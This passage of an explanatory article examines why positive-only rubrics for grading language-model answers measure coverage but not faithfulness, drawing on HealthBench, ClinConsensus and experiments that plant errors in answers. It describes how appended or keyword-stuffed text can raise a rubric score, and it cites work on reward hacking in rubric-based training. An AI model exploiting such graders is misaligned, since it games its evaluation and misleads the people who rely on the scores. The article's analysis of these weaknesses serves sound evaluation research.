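# Positive-only rubrics: why meeting every expected criterion does not show that a response is faithful

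## How a rubric turns a response into a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response, each with a point value. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays, and AI developers now use them to grade long answers written by language models, such as a reply to a patient's question, a research report or a summary of a clinical trial. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, adds up the points for the met ones and divides by the maximum. The result looks like a grade for the whole answer, but whether it indicates that the answer is true depends on the criteria.

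### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

Some questions need no rubric because a program can check the response, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the answer key or running code against tests. Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key or tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places rubrics between these automatic checks and a simple overall preference for one answer over another.

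Medicine went through this change quickly. Early work tested medical models on multiple-choice exam questions, but *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that real medical use is open-ended and often has no single verifiable answer. Having clinicians read every reply remains the gold standard but does not scale. A language model can assign overall grades cheaply, but its biases are often unrelated to clinical correctness. Rubrics split the work between the two. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes a system in which physicians write the weighted criteria once and a model then applies them to any number of responses.

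Some rubrics are not written by experts, and even expert rubrics can be written with some help from a language model. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 65 open questions in AI research. Its rubrics began with insights that a language model extracted from papers and discussion records. Annotators with a background in AI turned these into weighted criteria, and a second researcher reviewed the draft. The weights run from 1 for something nice to have to 3 for a core finding, and a question has about 14 criteria on average.

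Gunjal and colleagues had language models write all the criteria, 7 to 20 per question, from a reference answer. Models trained on such rubrics scored 35.9% on a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer and 34.8% when humans wrote them. Other rubrics draw on existing documents. ResearchQA, which *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, takes some of its criteria from survey papers and covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields. *RubricHub* (2026) lists another method, inferring criteria from pairs of answers where the better one is already known.

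The judge, usually a language model but sometimes a person, decides whether the response meets each criterion. A model judge is commonly given the response and one criterion, returns true or false, and is then called again separately for the next criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) explain in *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework, that the calls are separate because a judge that rates several qualities at once tends to let its rating of one affect the others. Scoring one response can therefore take 10 or 20 calls.

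Judges differ mostly in how strict they are. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three judge models grade the same responses from 20 systems. The three rankings were nearly identical, but the most lenient judge gave scores about 12 points out of 100 higher than the strictest. Rao and Callison-Burch saw a similar gap on ResearcherBench, where OpenAI's Deep Research scored 0.62 with one judge and 0.77 with another. So an absolute score means little without the name of the judge. The following example, in which the judge makes no mistakes, shows a separate weakness.

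### One trial, three summaries

For example, a model has to summarise a short report of a trial in which 240 adults took a drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Blood pressure fell 8 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) more on the drug than on the placebo. Dizziness led 6% of patients to stop the drug, and nobody over 75 took part. The rubric for the summary has four criteria worth 10 points in total.

Of three answers submitted, Answer F gives all of it correctly. Answer U covers the same points but puts the share of patients who stopped at under 1% and falsely adds that the drug prevents strokes. Answer P is accurate but leaves out the 12 weeks.

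| Criterion | Points | Answer F | Answer U | Answer P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the 8 mmHg difference | 3 | met | met | met |
| States the 12 weeks | 2 | met | met | not met |
| Mentions dizziness as a reason for stopping | 2 | met | met | met |
| Says that nobody over 75 took part | 3 | met | met | met |
| **Score** | **10** | **10/10** | **10/10** | **8/10** |

Every verdict in the table is correct. The third criterion requires a mention of dizziness as a reason for stopping, and Answer U mentions it. The criterion contains no figure, so a judge that follows the wording has no reason to withhold the 2 points, even though U gives the figure as fewer than one patient in a hundred when it is roughly one in seventeen. No criterion covers strokes. A doctor who relied on U would understand the drug less accurately than one who relied on P, yet U scores two points higher.

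All four items are presence criteria, which a response meets by containing some expected content. An absence criterion instead checks that something unwanted, such as a false statement, is not there. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the grader classifies each criterion by its wording before looking at any response. "Correctly states that X" is still a presence criterion under that test, while "contains no errors" is an absence criterion.

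A positive-only rubric consists entirely of presence criteria, which award points for something the response contains. Positive weights alone do not make a rubric positive-only, because a criterion can also award points for an absence. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, phrase their pitfalls so that avoiding them earns credit, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

### Why the score is a weighted recall

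Let a rubric have *n* criteria. Write *w*ᵢ for the points of criterion *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the judge finds it met and 0 if not. The score is the sum of the points for met criteria divided by the sum of all points:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

For Answer P, this gives (3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 0.8. Xu and colleagues use this formula and call the result a coverage score. *Autorubric* gives a more general formula that also allows negative weights. It reduces to this one when every weight is positive and every verdict is yes or no.

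In information retrieval, recall is the share of all relevant items that a search finds. In a rubric, the relevant items are the criteria. If all the criteria carry the same weight, the weight cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving the number of criteria met divided by the total number of criteria, which is recall. ResearchQA scores its answers this way. If the weights differ, a 3-point criterion counts as three relevant items that a response either contains or misses together, so the trial rubric has ten items and Answer P contains eight of them. Coverage, the weighted share of the expected content that a response contains, is therefore a weighted recall.

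Both sums run over the criteria, so a sentence in the response affects the score only if it switches some *c*ᵢ from 0 to 1 or back, regardless of whether the sentence is true. Answer U could claim that the drug also cures migraine and reverses hair loss and still score 10 out of 10, as long as it kept the four expected statements.

Precision, the counterpart of recall, is the share of the found items that are relevant. For a written answer, the version that matters is claim precision, the share of the response's claims that the source or the facts support. The denominator is the number of claims in the response rather than the number of rubric items, so claims outside the rubric also affect the score. Answers F and P both have a claim precision of 1. Answer U scores lower however one divides it into claims, because at least two of them are wrong.

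Measuring claim precision means splitting the response into claims and checking each one. This takes far more work than checking four criteria, so benchmarks understandably stop at coverage. Coverage and precision measure different things, however, and in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend scoring the completeness and correctness of clinical answers separately.

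Because *c*ᵢ is all or nothing, a score also depends on how much the rubric's author puts into each criterion. Dixit and Hosseini studied criteria of the form "at least one of the following" in a medical benchmark, split each into smaller criteria that shared its points, and regraded the same responses. Of 219 such criteria, 52 had given full credit to a response that satisfied exactly one item on the list. After the split, scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points out of 100, depending on which models wrote and graded the answers. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores, because a response could now earn part of the points. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change, but the absolute level of a coverage score partly reflects how the rubric's author divided the expected content into criteria.

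### Faithful to what?

A faithful response neither adds to nor distorts what its source or the established facts support. Answer U contains one distortion and one addition. Its "under 1%" is a distortion because it states expected content wrongly. A distortion can also change a finding's scope, such as by extending it to people over 75, or its certainty, by turning "may" into "does". The sentence about strokes is an addition because neither the source nor the facts support it and no criterion required it.

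Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew an earlier version of this distinction for summarisation in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what the document says, from extrinsic ones, which add material it does not contain. One of their documents was a news article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for London mayor. One summary called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions Khan but not in that role. Another gave Goldsmith the name Nigel, which is extrinsic because that name does not appear in the article.

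A third summary dated the election to 2016, which is correct, but the article does not give the year. Whether this is an error depends on the standard. Faithfulness concerns what the source supports, while factuality concerns what is true of the world, so the added year is factual but not faithful. Conversely, if the trial report had misprinted 3 mmHg as 8, a summary that repeated the 8 would be faithful to the report but wrong about the drug.

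*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the distinction in logical form. Let *D* be the document, *E* the reliable knowledge outside it, and *s* a sentence of the summary.

- If *D* implies *s*, the document supports the sentence.
- If *D* implies that *s* is false, the sentence contradicts the document.
- If *D* does not settle the matter but *D* and *E* together imply *s*, the sentence is true with outside help.
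- If *D* does not contradict *s*, and even *D* and *E* together do not imply it, the sentence is a fabrication.

In their example of the third case, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket, and a summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows what the jacket means can connect the two.

That middle case is common enough to affect a measurement. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences, many from then-recent models such as GPT-5. On average, about 9% of a model's sentences needed outside knowledge, while about 6% of GPT-5's were plainly unfaithful. A checker that counts the 9% as errors will report a considerably higher error rate than one that accepts them.

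Researchers have not agreed on whether to judge a response against its source or against established facts. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept background knowledge in a summary if it was true, but in their sample, which came from much weaker models, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Whoever builds a rubric has to choose a standard. For a trial summary, the natural standard is the source, and by that standard even the true statement that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke does not belong in the answer. For a patient's question with no document attached, the rubric has to rely on established facts. Answer U's stroke claim fails by either standard.

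### HealthBench, a rubric benchmark with penalties

HealthBench, perhaps the best-known rubric benchmark, is not positive-only. OpenAI published it in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria. The median is 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported HealthBench results in the documents that accompany their models.

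Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) quote a positive and a negative criterion. A response earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The researchers used a large part of the benchmark, in which about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. A response's score is its total points divided by the positive points available, so a bad enough response can score below zero, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes. Only the average over all conversations has a minimum of 0.

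The sample rubric in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, has four positive criteria worth 22 points in total and an 8-point penalty for fabricated clinical information. A response that met all four criteria but also fabricated clinical information would score 14 out of 22 if the judge noticed the fabrication. Without the penalty, it would score 22.

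## What a full score proves for each kind of criterion

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a full score to a response that contains fabrications. A presence criterion is met when some part of the response contains the expected content, but a response is faithful only if every claim in it is supported. Meeting more presence criteria therefore doesn't show that the rest of the response is faithful.

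### From "some" to "every"

Let *r* be a response and *x* any claim in it. A presence criterion says that at least one claim in *r* has a certain property *A*, such as giving the length of the trial as 12 weeks. Faithfulness says that the source supports every claim in *r*. With *S*(*x*) for "the source supports *x*", the two look like this:

$$r \text{ meets criterion } i:\ \ \exists x \in r\ \, A_i(x) \qquad\qquad r \text{ is faithful}:\ \ \forall x \in r\ \, S(x)$$

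A full score on a positive-only rubric gives *n* statements of the form on the left. To infer the statement on the right, we must also assume that the response makes no claims beyond those the criteria describe and gets every detail of those claims right. Hardly any long answer meets both conditions. Answer U shows that the inference fails, because it contains all four expected statements and also a claim about strokes that the trial report does not support. Adding more presence criteria would not fix this, because U could meet them too and still contain the claim about strokes.

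Nor does being faithful guarantee a full score. Answer P is faithful and scores 8. An empty response scores 0, although it contains nothing unsupported because it makes no claims.

A full score shows that the response contains each expected item somewhere. This is useful, since a doctor who reads U will at least learn that nobody over 75 took part, but it holds only if the judge's verdicts are correct. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a judge scored three code patches at 0.76 and a fourth at 0.24, although all four made only the same effective change to one setting of the web framework Django. Better judges can reduce such errors, but even when every verdict is correct, a full score shows only that some statements in the response match the expected items, not that every statement is faithful.

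### Appending text never lowers the score

Suppose the judge applies presence criteria literally. If a response contains a passage that meets a criterion, the same response with more text at the end still contains that passage. Write *r* + *t* for the response with text *t* appended. Then, for every criterion,

$$c_i(r+t) \ge c_i(r), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(r+t)}{\sum_i w_i} \ \ge\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(r)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

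The second step requires only that all points are positive, as they are in a positive-only rubric. Appended text can therefore raise the score or leave it unchanged, whether the text is true, false or nonsense. Similarly, deleting a sentence can never raise the score.

Suppose the author of Answer P adds the sentence "The trial lasted 12 weeks and showed that the drug prevents strokes." P now scores 10, because the true statement about the trial's length meets the criterion P had missed, and the false claim about strokes doesn't affect the score. If an editor removes the stroke claim from Answer U, U becomes a better summary but still scores 10. An author who has forgotten how long the trial ran could even write that it lasted 8 weeks, then that it lasted 12, then 24, and a literal judge would mark the criterion as met.

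Outside medicine, too, a response can meet every criterion and still reach a false conclusion. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces three criteria for a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. A response earns 10 points for stating that temperature affects the pH of pure water, which can therefore differ from 7. It earns 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. An answer could earn all 23 points and still conclude that hot pure water is acidic. That conclusion is wrong because the water still contains equal numbers of hydrogen and hydroxide ions and so remains neutral.

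Under a positive-only rubric, adding text to a response cannot lower its score, but it raises the score only if the new text meets another criterion. Longer answers therefore do not necessarily score higher in practice. In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, response length hardly correlated with score (0.056), and the correlation was still a modest 0.212 after the researchers controlled for the model and the case.

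### Seven categories and their share of the points

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a real rubric consists of presence criteria. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts from their RubricHub training rubrics by what the judge has to check, and did the same for HealthBench. For each category, the table gives an example from the training rubrics, the category's share of the points in both collections, and what follows if the judge correctly finds that the response meets the criterion.

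| Category | Example | Training rubrics | HealthBench | What follows if the response meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options for a disease | 3.3% | 4.7% | The subject comes up, perhaps with errors |
| Enumeration | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% | Enough correct items appear, perhaps among wrong ones |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 31.6% | That fact appears somewhere |
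| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to consult a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 18.6% | The advice appears somewhere |
| Style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 8.6% | The text is readable |
| **All presence** | | **90.2%** | **76.1%** | |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 7.8% | No claim in the response is medically false |
| Constraint | Does not fabricate eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 14.7% | That particular fault is absent |
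| **All absence** | | **8.6%** | **22.5%** | |

About 1% of the points in each collection fit no category. Agnoli and colleagues found that roughly 30% of criteria describe content to avoid. The HealthBench figure of 22.5% is lower, but it is a share of points rather than criteria, so the two need not agree.

According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the imbalance arises because a rubric's author can list all the facts, names and disclaimers that belong in a good answer, but not all the ways an answer can mislead, ramble, overstate its case or be subtly false.

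The style category fits the presence group badly. "Uses clear language without jargon" describes the whole response, so a response could lose those points if a paragraph of jargon were appended. Strictly, the appending result covers only the other four presence categories, which hold 79.0% of the points in the training rubrics and 67.5% in HealthBench. Style criteria do not check truth in any case. The sorting within the presence group is also rough. For example, the language model put a HealthBench criterion about the overlap between venous dermatitis and other skin conditions under enumeration, although the criterion reads more like a specific assertion.

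How much it proves to meet a criterion that lists examples depends partly on the grading instructions. Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. both tell their judges that when a criterion says "such as", the response need not include every example. A response to a question about saving electricity can then mention only LED bulbs and still meet a criterion that also names thermostats and unplugged devices.

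Some points are also much easier to earn than others. A stock sentence at the end of the answer can satisfy many of the criteria that ask for a safety disclaimer. In *ClinConsensus*, models met the recurring criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance 60.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for criteria on the clinical content of the specific case. Two responses with equal scores may therefore differ considerably in how much clinical content they include.

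### The sign of the points does not settle the kind

Criteria that check for an absence don't necessarily carry negative points. In the training rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues, every criterion carries positive points, including the 8.6% by weight that check for an absence.

Conversely, some HealthBench criteria carry negative points but still measure coverage, because they penalize omissions. In one conversation, the user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. One of the criteria that Wang and colleagues reproduce for it deducts 5 points if the response does not advise seeking professional help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse, or if numbness develops.

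| | Positive points | Negative points |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks for expected content** | States the 8 mmHg difference (+3) | Does not advise seeking help if symptoms worsen (−5) |
| **Checks for unwanted content** | Contains no medically incorrect statements | Recommends a double dose of warfarin (−8) |

A line of algebra makes the point about omissions exact. Let *a* be 1 if the response gives the advice and 0 if it does not. The deduction is then

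$$-5\,(1-a) = 5a - 5$$

which is a 5-point presence criterion minus a constant that is the same for every response. Appending the missing advice raises the total by 5 points, just as it would if the criterion had been worth +5 from the start.

Rewriting the 5-point deduction for omitting the advice as a 5-point criterion for including it changes only the level of the score. The neck-pain rubric also has criteria worth 9 and 6 points. On these three criteria alone, a response that meets both positive ones but omits the advice scores (15 − 5) / 15, or 0.67. With the rewritten criterion, the same response scores 15 / 20, or 0.75, because the maximum is higher. A response that also includes the advice scores 1 under either version.

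Conversely, a rubric with no negative points can catch Answer U. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) instruct GPT-5 to write rubrics in which every criterion is worth 1, 2 or 3 points. For summaries, translations and other tasks tied to a source, their template calls for criteria on whether the response avoids facts, conclusions and causal relations that are not in the source. If the trial rubric had such a criterion, worth 3 points, U would come last with 10 points out of 13, behind P with 11 and F with 13.

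Mixing signs and kinds of criteria can confuse a judge, because meeting a criterion is sometimes good and sometimes bad. The grading prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues includes two worked examples of this. In one, the criterion is "Is overly verbose", and the judge has to answer "false" for a concise response. The neck-pain criterion is harder to judge, because a good response has to receive "false" for "does not advise". A rubric author who wants the response to include the advice can avoid the double negative by awarding points for it.

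### Sorting the criteria of a rubric

Neither a criterion's sign nor its wording is a safe guide, so it is better to sort criteria by how changes to the text would affect the verdict.

1. For each criterion, state what the response has to be like to get the better outcome, which means earning the points or escaping the deduction.
2. Imagine a response that gets the better outcome, and append a sentence to it. If no sentence could spoil the outcome, the criterion checks for presence. If some sentence could, it checks at least partly for an absence.
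3. For each presence criterion, change a detail of the expected content, such as a number, the scope or the degree of certainty. If the response still meets the criterion, the criterion checks the topic and not the fact.
4. Add up the points in each group, ignoring minus signs.

The empty response offers a quick cross-check on the second step, because it fails every presence criterion and passes every absence criterion.

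*ClinConsensus* shows why the second step is more reliable than the wording. Its physicians consulted a bank of 73 general criteria when they wrote the rubrics. Under one of these, the system should avoid inventing medical content such as fictitious drugs. Appending one sentence about an imaginary drug would make a passing response fail, so the criterion checks for an absence. Under another, the system should avoid completely withholding content it could safely give when some information is missing. A response meets this one as soon as it gives some of that content, so it is a presence criterion despite the word "avoid".

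The third step borrows from *Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing and refining rubrics. One of its prompts gives a language model a list of a task's requirements and has it check whether the existing rubric covers each one. A criterion counts as coverage only if it would fail a response that violates the requirement. A general criterion such as "the response is well-organized" gets no credit. If the task calls for a comparison on cost and speed and the rubric mentions only cost, the verdict is "partial". Weng and colleagues similarly warn against rubrics that only check whether A or B is mentioned, because a model can satisfy them by stuffing the answer with keywords.

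All four criteria in the trial rubric are presence criteria, and together they carry all 10 points. Three also require the correct value, so a summary that gave the drop as 18 mmHg, the duration as 8 weeks or the age limit as 65 would fail the corresponding criterion. The dizziness criterion accepts any figure. Sorting also covers only the criteria in the rubric. As *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* notes for code, a response can violate an omitted requirement without affecting its score.

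### Errors that presence criteria do catch

A criterion that states the exact fact catches a distortion of that fact. If the dizziness criterion read "States that dizziness led 6% of patients to stop the drug", Answer U would lose 2 points and fall level with P at 8. Specific assertions hold about half of the points in the training rubrics and nearly a third in HealthBench, so the protection is considerable, but it covers only the facts on the list and depends on the judge checking the details. In the training experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues, 21.1% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit were due to a match of broad topic. Farrow and colleagues planted errors in medical answers to measure how often a rubric separates the flawed version from the sound one.

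Words such as "only" and "exactly" can also restrict what else the response contains. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who is about to send rows of opening brackets for the model to close, but for now wants just the reply READY. The rubric's one criterion is "The response consists only of the exact word READY." A full score here establishes the entire content of the response, because any addition would fail the criterion.

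However, a word like "exactly" or "only" restricts just what it applies to. "Contains exactly three paragraphs" excludes a fourth paragraph but not a false sentence in the second. Similarly, a trial summary could meet "States that blood pressure fell by exactly 8 mmHg more than on placebo" and still include the stroke claim. "Names only benefits that the trial measured" would catch that claim, but it takes more work to apply. Checking "only" is trivial for a one-word reply, but for a page-long summary the judge has to find every claimed benefit and compare it with the source.

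A judge may also mark a response down for contradicting itself. Liu and Wang call a firm requirement a hard rule, and instruct their judge to give 0 on it if the response omits or contradicts what it requires. Under that instruction, the author who lists 8, 12 and 24 weeks no longer gets the 2 points. Appended text can therefore lower a score, so the appending result holds only for text that contradicts nothing on the list. Answer U still loses no points for its two errors, because no criterion mentions strokes and the one on dizziness gives no figure for "under 1%" to contradict.

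### Why a strong judge does not make up for the rubric

The usual instructions forbid a judge from marking Answer U down for the stroke claim, even if it can recognise that the claim has no basis. Liu and Wang instruct their judge to "judge only the supplied rubrics" and to add no implicit criteria. It must return exactly one judgement for each criterion and may not give an overall score. The main judge that Wang and colleagues use returns a list of true and false values with no explanations, and the one in *ClinConsensus* sees a single criterion at a time. None of these formats lets the judge record an error that no criterion covers. To penalise U for the stroke claim, the judge would have to state falsely that U does not mention dizziness or does not give the 12 weeks.

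Judges are instructed not to add criteria of their own because two responses to the same prompt may then face different standards, and nobody can tell from a low score which requirement a response failed. A stronger judge follows these instructions more closely and measures more accurately how much of the rubric a response covers, but this doesn't make the score a better measure of whether the response is true. In a training experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same three frontier models mostly preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric and the original model's answers when they graded without it.

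The reply is more convincing where a criterion leaves room for judgement. Besides hard rules, Liu and Wang's rubrics contain criteria that the judge scores from 0 to 100. On criteria about correctness, a materially wrong central claim should normally keep the score below 40. Such an error then lowers the score, but only because the rubric has a criterion about correctness. Weng and colleagues have a model give each response an overall mark from 0 to 10, separate from the rubric. They reason that judging criteria one by one can miss how the parts of a response work together. A judge giving an overall mark may well penalize the stroke claim, but that would lower only the overall mark and leave U's rubric score at 10.

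### Benchmarks that call their score coverage

Some benchmarks name their score after what it measures. ResearcherBench calls its score "coverage", and Rao and Callison-Burch keep that name when they regrade its systems on all 931 criteria. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 0.692, so its reports left out almost a third of the weighted content that the rubrics expected. That is useful to anyone choosing a research tool, but it does not mean the reports were 69% correct, because the score doesn't take their other claims into account.

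*ClinConsensus* calls its measure the Clinician-Anchored Coverage Score. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 unweighted yes-or-no criteria, and a response that meets *s* of them receives

$$\frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

A response that meets 9 of the 30 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 10 scores 4.8%, one that meets 15 scores 28.6%, and only one that meets all 30 scores 100%. The threshold prevents a model from earning a respectable average by meeting a few criteria in each case, but it does not make the score a measure of accuracy. Meeting another criterion never lowers the score, so if all of a case's criteria check for presence, adding text cannot lower it either.

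The threshold of 10 comes from doctors' answers. Physicians wrote responses to 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded them against the same rubrics. On average, the responses met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 language models met between 39.6% and 52.1% on the full benchmark, as graded by a model that was stricter than physicians. These percentages show only how much of the list the responses covered. The doctors left out much of what their colleagues had listed, but a short response can do that and still be correct throughout. If the percentages measured correctness, about two-thirds of what the doctors wrote would be wrong, and every model would be more reliable than they are.

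The benchmark's creators acknowledge that equal-weight criteria do not capture how much errors differ in clinical severity and do not replace a complete safety audit. They leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

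## Testing whether a rubric notices a known error

Reading a rubric's criteria shows which errors it could miss. To measure how many it does miss, the rubric's author can add one error to a response, change nothing else, and grade both versions. If the scores are equal, the rubric and its judge together missed the added error.

Software developers have long used mutation testing to check their tests. They put small faults into a working program and count how many the tests catch. *Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rubrics. In one example, a user asked for a tahini recipe. One model wrote a sound recipe, and another then replaced its warning that burnt sesame seeds taste bitter with the false claim that toasting removes all the seeds' oils. The rubric had seven criteria, covering matters such as the ingredients and the order of the steps, and both versions scored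 100. After the system added a criterion on factual accuracy and revised two others, the flawed recipe scored 87.5.

### Counting wins, ties and losses

One pair shows only that the rubric fails to penalize one error, so the test needs many pairs. A pair is a win if the sound version scores higher, a tie if the scores are equal, and a loss if the flawed version scores higher. Here are five pairs for the trial rubric, four starting from Answer F and one from Answer P.

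| Planted error | Sound version | Flawed version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| F gives the difference as 18 mmHg instead of 8 | 10 | 7 | win |
| F says that nobody over 65 took part, instead of 75 | 10 | 7 | win |
| F says that under 1% stopped because of dizziness, instead of 6% | 10 | 10 | tie |
| F adds that the drug prevents strokes | 10 | 10 | tie |
| P adds that the drug prevented strokes over the trial's 12 weeks | 8 | 10 | loss |

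The loss arises because the false sentence happens to mention the length of the trial, which P had left out.

Paired AUROC condenses the three counts into one number. It is the share of wins plus half the share of ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{pairs}} = \frac{2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2}{5} = 0.6$$

The name comes from the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. The paired version compares each flawed response only with its own original. A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 is chance.

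Since the shares of wins, ties and losses add up to 1, the same number can also be written as

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{win share} - \text{loss share})$$

A value of 0.5 can therefore mean that every pair tied, or that half the pairs were wins and half were losses. A rubric whose scores are unaffected by the errors gets the same AUROC as random guessing, so the shares of wins, ties and losses are worth reporting as well.

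### Thirteen kinds of medical error

In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues published the results of this test on three medical benchmarks: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. HealthBench Professional is OpenAI's set of 525 tasks from clinicians' own work, such as writing notes or weighing up treatments. LiveMedBench regularly collects new cases from online medical consultations. OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers.

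The researchers drew up a list of 13 error types from published studies of medical models and revised it with a panel of clinicians. Many of the types change a fact or an instruction, so that the answer gives the wrong dose, the wrong threshold for acting (such as a blood pressure target) or a drug that is dangerous for this patient (a missed contraindication). In under-triage, the answer tells someone who needs urgent care to wait, and in over-triage it sends someone with a harmless complaint to hospital. Other types add something, such as an invented study or an unsupported second diagnosis. Two types remove a necessary step or a necessary question to the patient.

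Planting an error took several steps:

1. Two models decided independently whether a given error type could apply to the answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses a drug. Both had to agree.
2. Another model made the edit. It did not see the rubric's criteria.
3. A program checked the size of the edit. A dosage error could delete or change at most six tokens (words or parts of words) and add at most six.
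4. A further model checked that the answer now contained exactly one new error of the right type, that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly. An edit that failed got one more attempt.

Hiding the criteria in the second step is essential. If the model had written each error to contradict a criterion, the experiment would mostly have tested whether the judge could apply that criterion, and would have shown little about errors the rubric's author never thought of.

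This produced 1,921 pairs on HealthBench, 1,723 on HealthBench Professional and 2,700 on LiveMedBench. To check that the errors mattered, 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at 117 HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. They judged whether the change could alter the patient's diagnosis or management, and said yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews.

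One edit changed the painkiller suggested for a child's ear infection from acetaminophen or ibuprofen to aspirin. Both reviewers said this would change the child's care, because aspirin can cause serious harm in children. Another edit attached an invented registry of 15,000 cases to a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist said this would not change the patient's care, but a doctor thought the patient might consent because of it. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. Excluding those four types, agreement was 84%.

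### Most planted errors left the score unchanged

| Benchmark | Pairs | Win | Tie | Loss | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench did best, but even there the sound answer scored higher in less than a third of pairs. On HealthBench Professional, the AUROC was barely above chance. An outdated judge probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers graded that benchmark with GPT-5.4 and the other two with the older GPT-4.1.

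The flawed answer sometimes scored higher, which can happen because the judge grades every criterion separately for each version, and a single inconsistent verdict can turn a tie into a win or a loss. When Farrow and colleagues regraded the HealthBench pairs with the same judge on another day, 13% changed outcome, although the overall rates hardly moved. Some of the wins must be noise too. If inconsistent verdicts explain all the losses and help each version equally often, they would also account for about 11 of the 31 percentage points of wins. That would leave about one pair in five where the error itself lowered the score.

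HealthBench Professional averages only 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, so an error has fewer chances to affect the score. Adding criteria is not enough, because HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no higher AUROC (the correlation was 0.01). When scores were not tied, the sound answer scored higher 88% of the time on the questions with the fewest criteria and 68% on those with the most. The additional criteria broke some ties in favor of the sound answer and others in favor of the answer with the error.

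These results also show that a rubric with penalties can miss errors, just as a positive-only one can. HealthBench and HealthBench Professional both have penalties, but most planted errors still do not lower the score, because a penalty written for one error, such as doubling a dose of warfarin, does not apply to another, such as a wrong dose of paracetamol. The experiment does not separate positive from negative criteria, so it does not estimate how much worse a positive-only rubric would do.

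### Wrong doses and invented studies

The results behind these averages differ greatly between error types. The table gives the HealthBench results for 12 of the 13 types. It omits failure to ask for information, which had only six pairs. The second column is the share of clinical reviews in which the reviewer said the error could change diagnosis or management. The third is the share of planted errors for which the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a majority vote of three models.

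| Error type | Could change care | No relevant criterion | Win | Tie | Loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0.846 |
| Treatment error | 94% | 45% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 0.774 |
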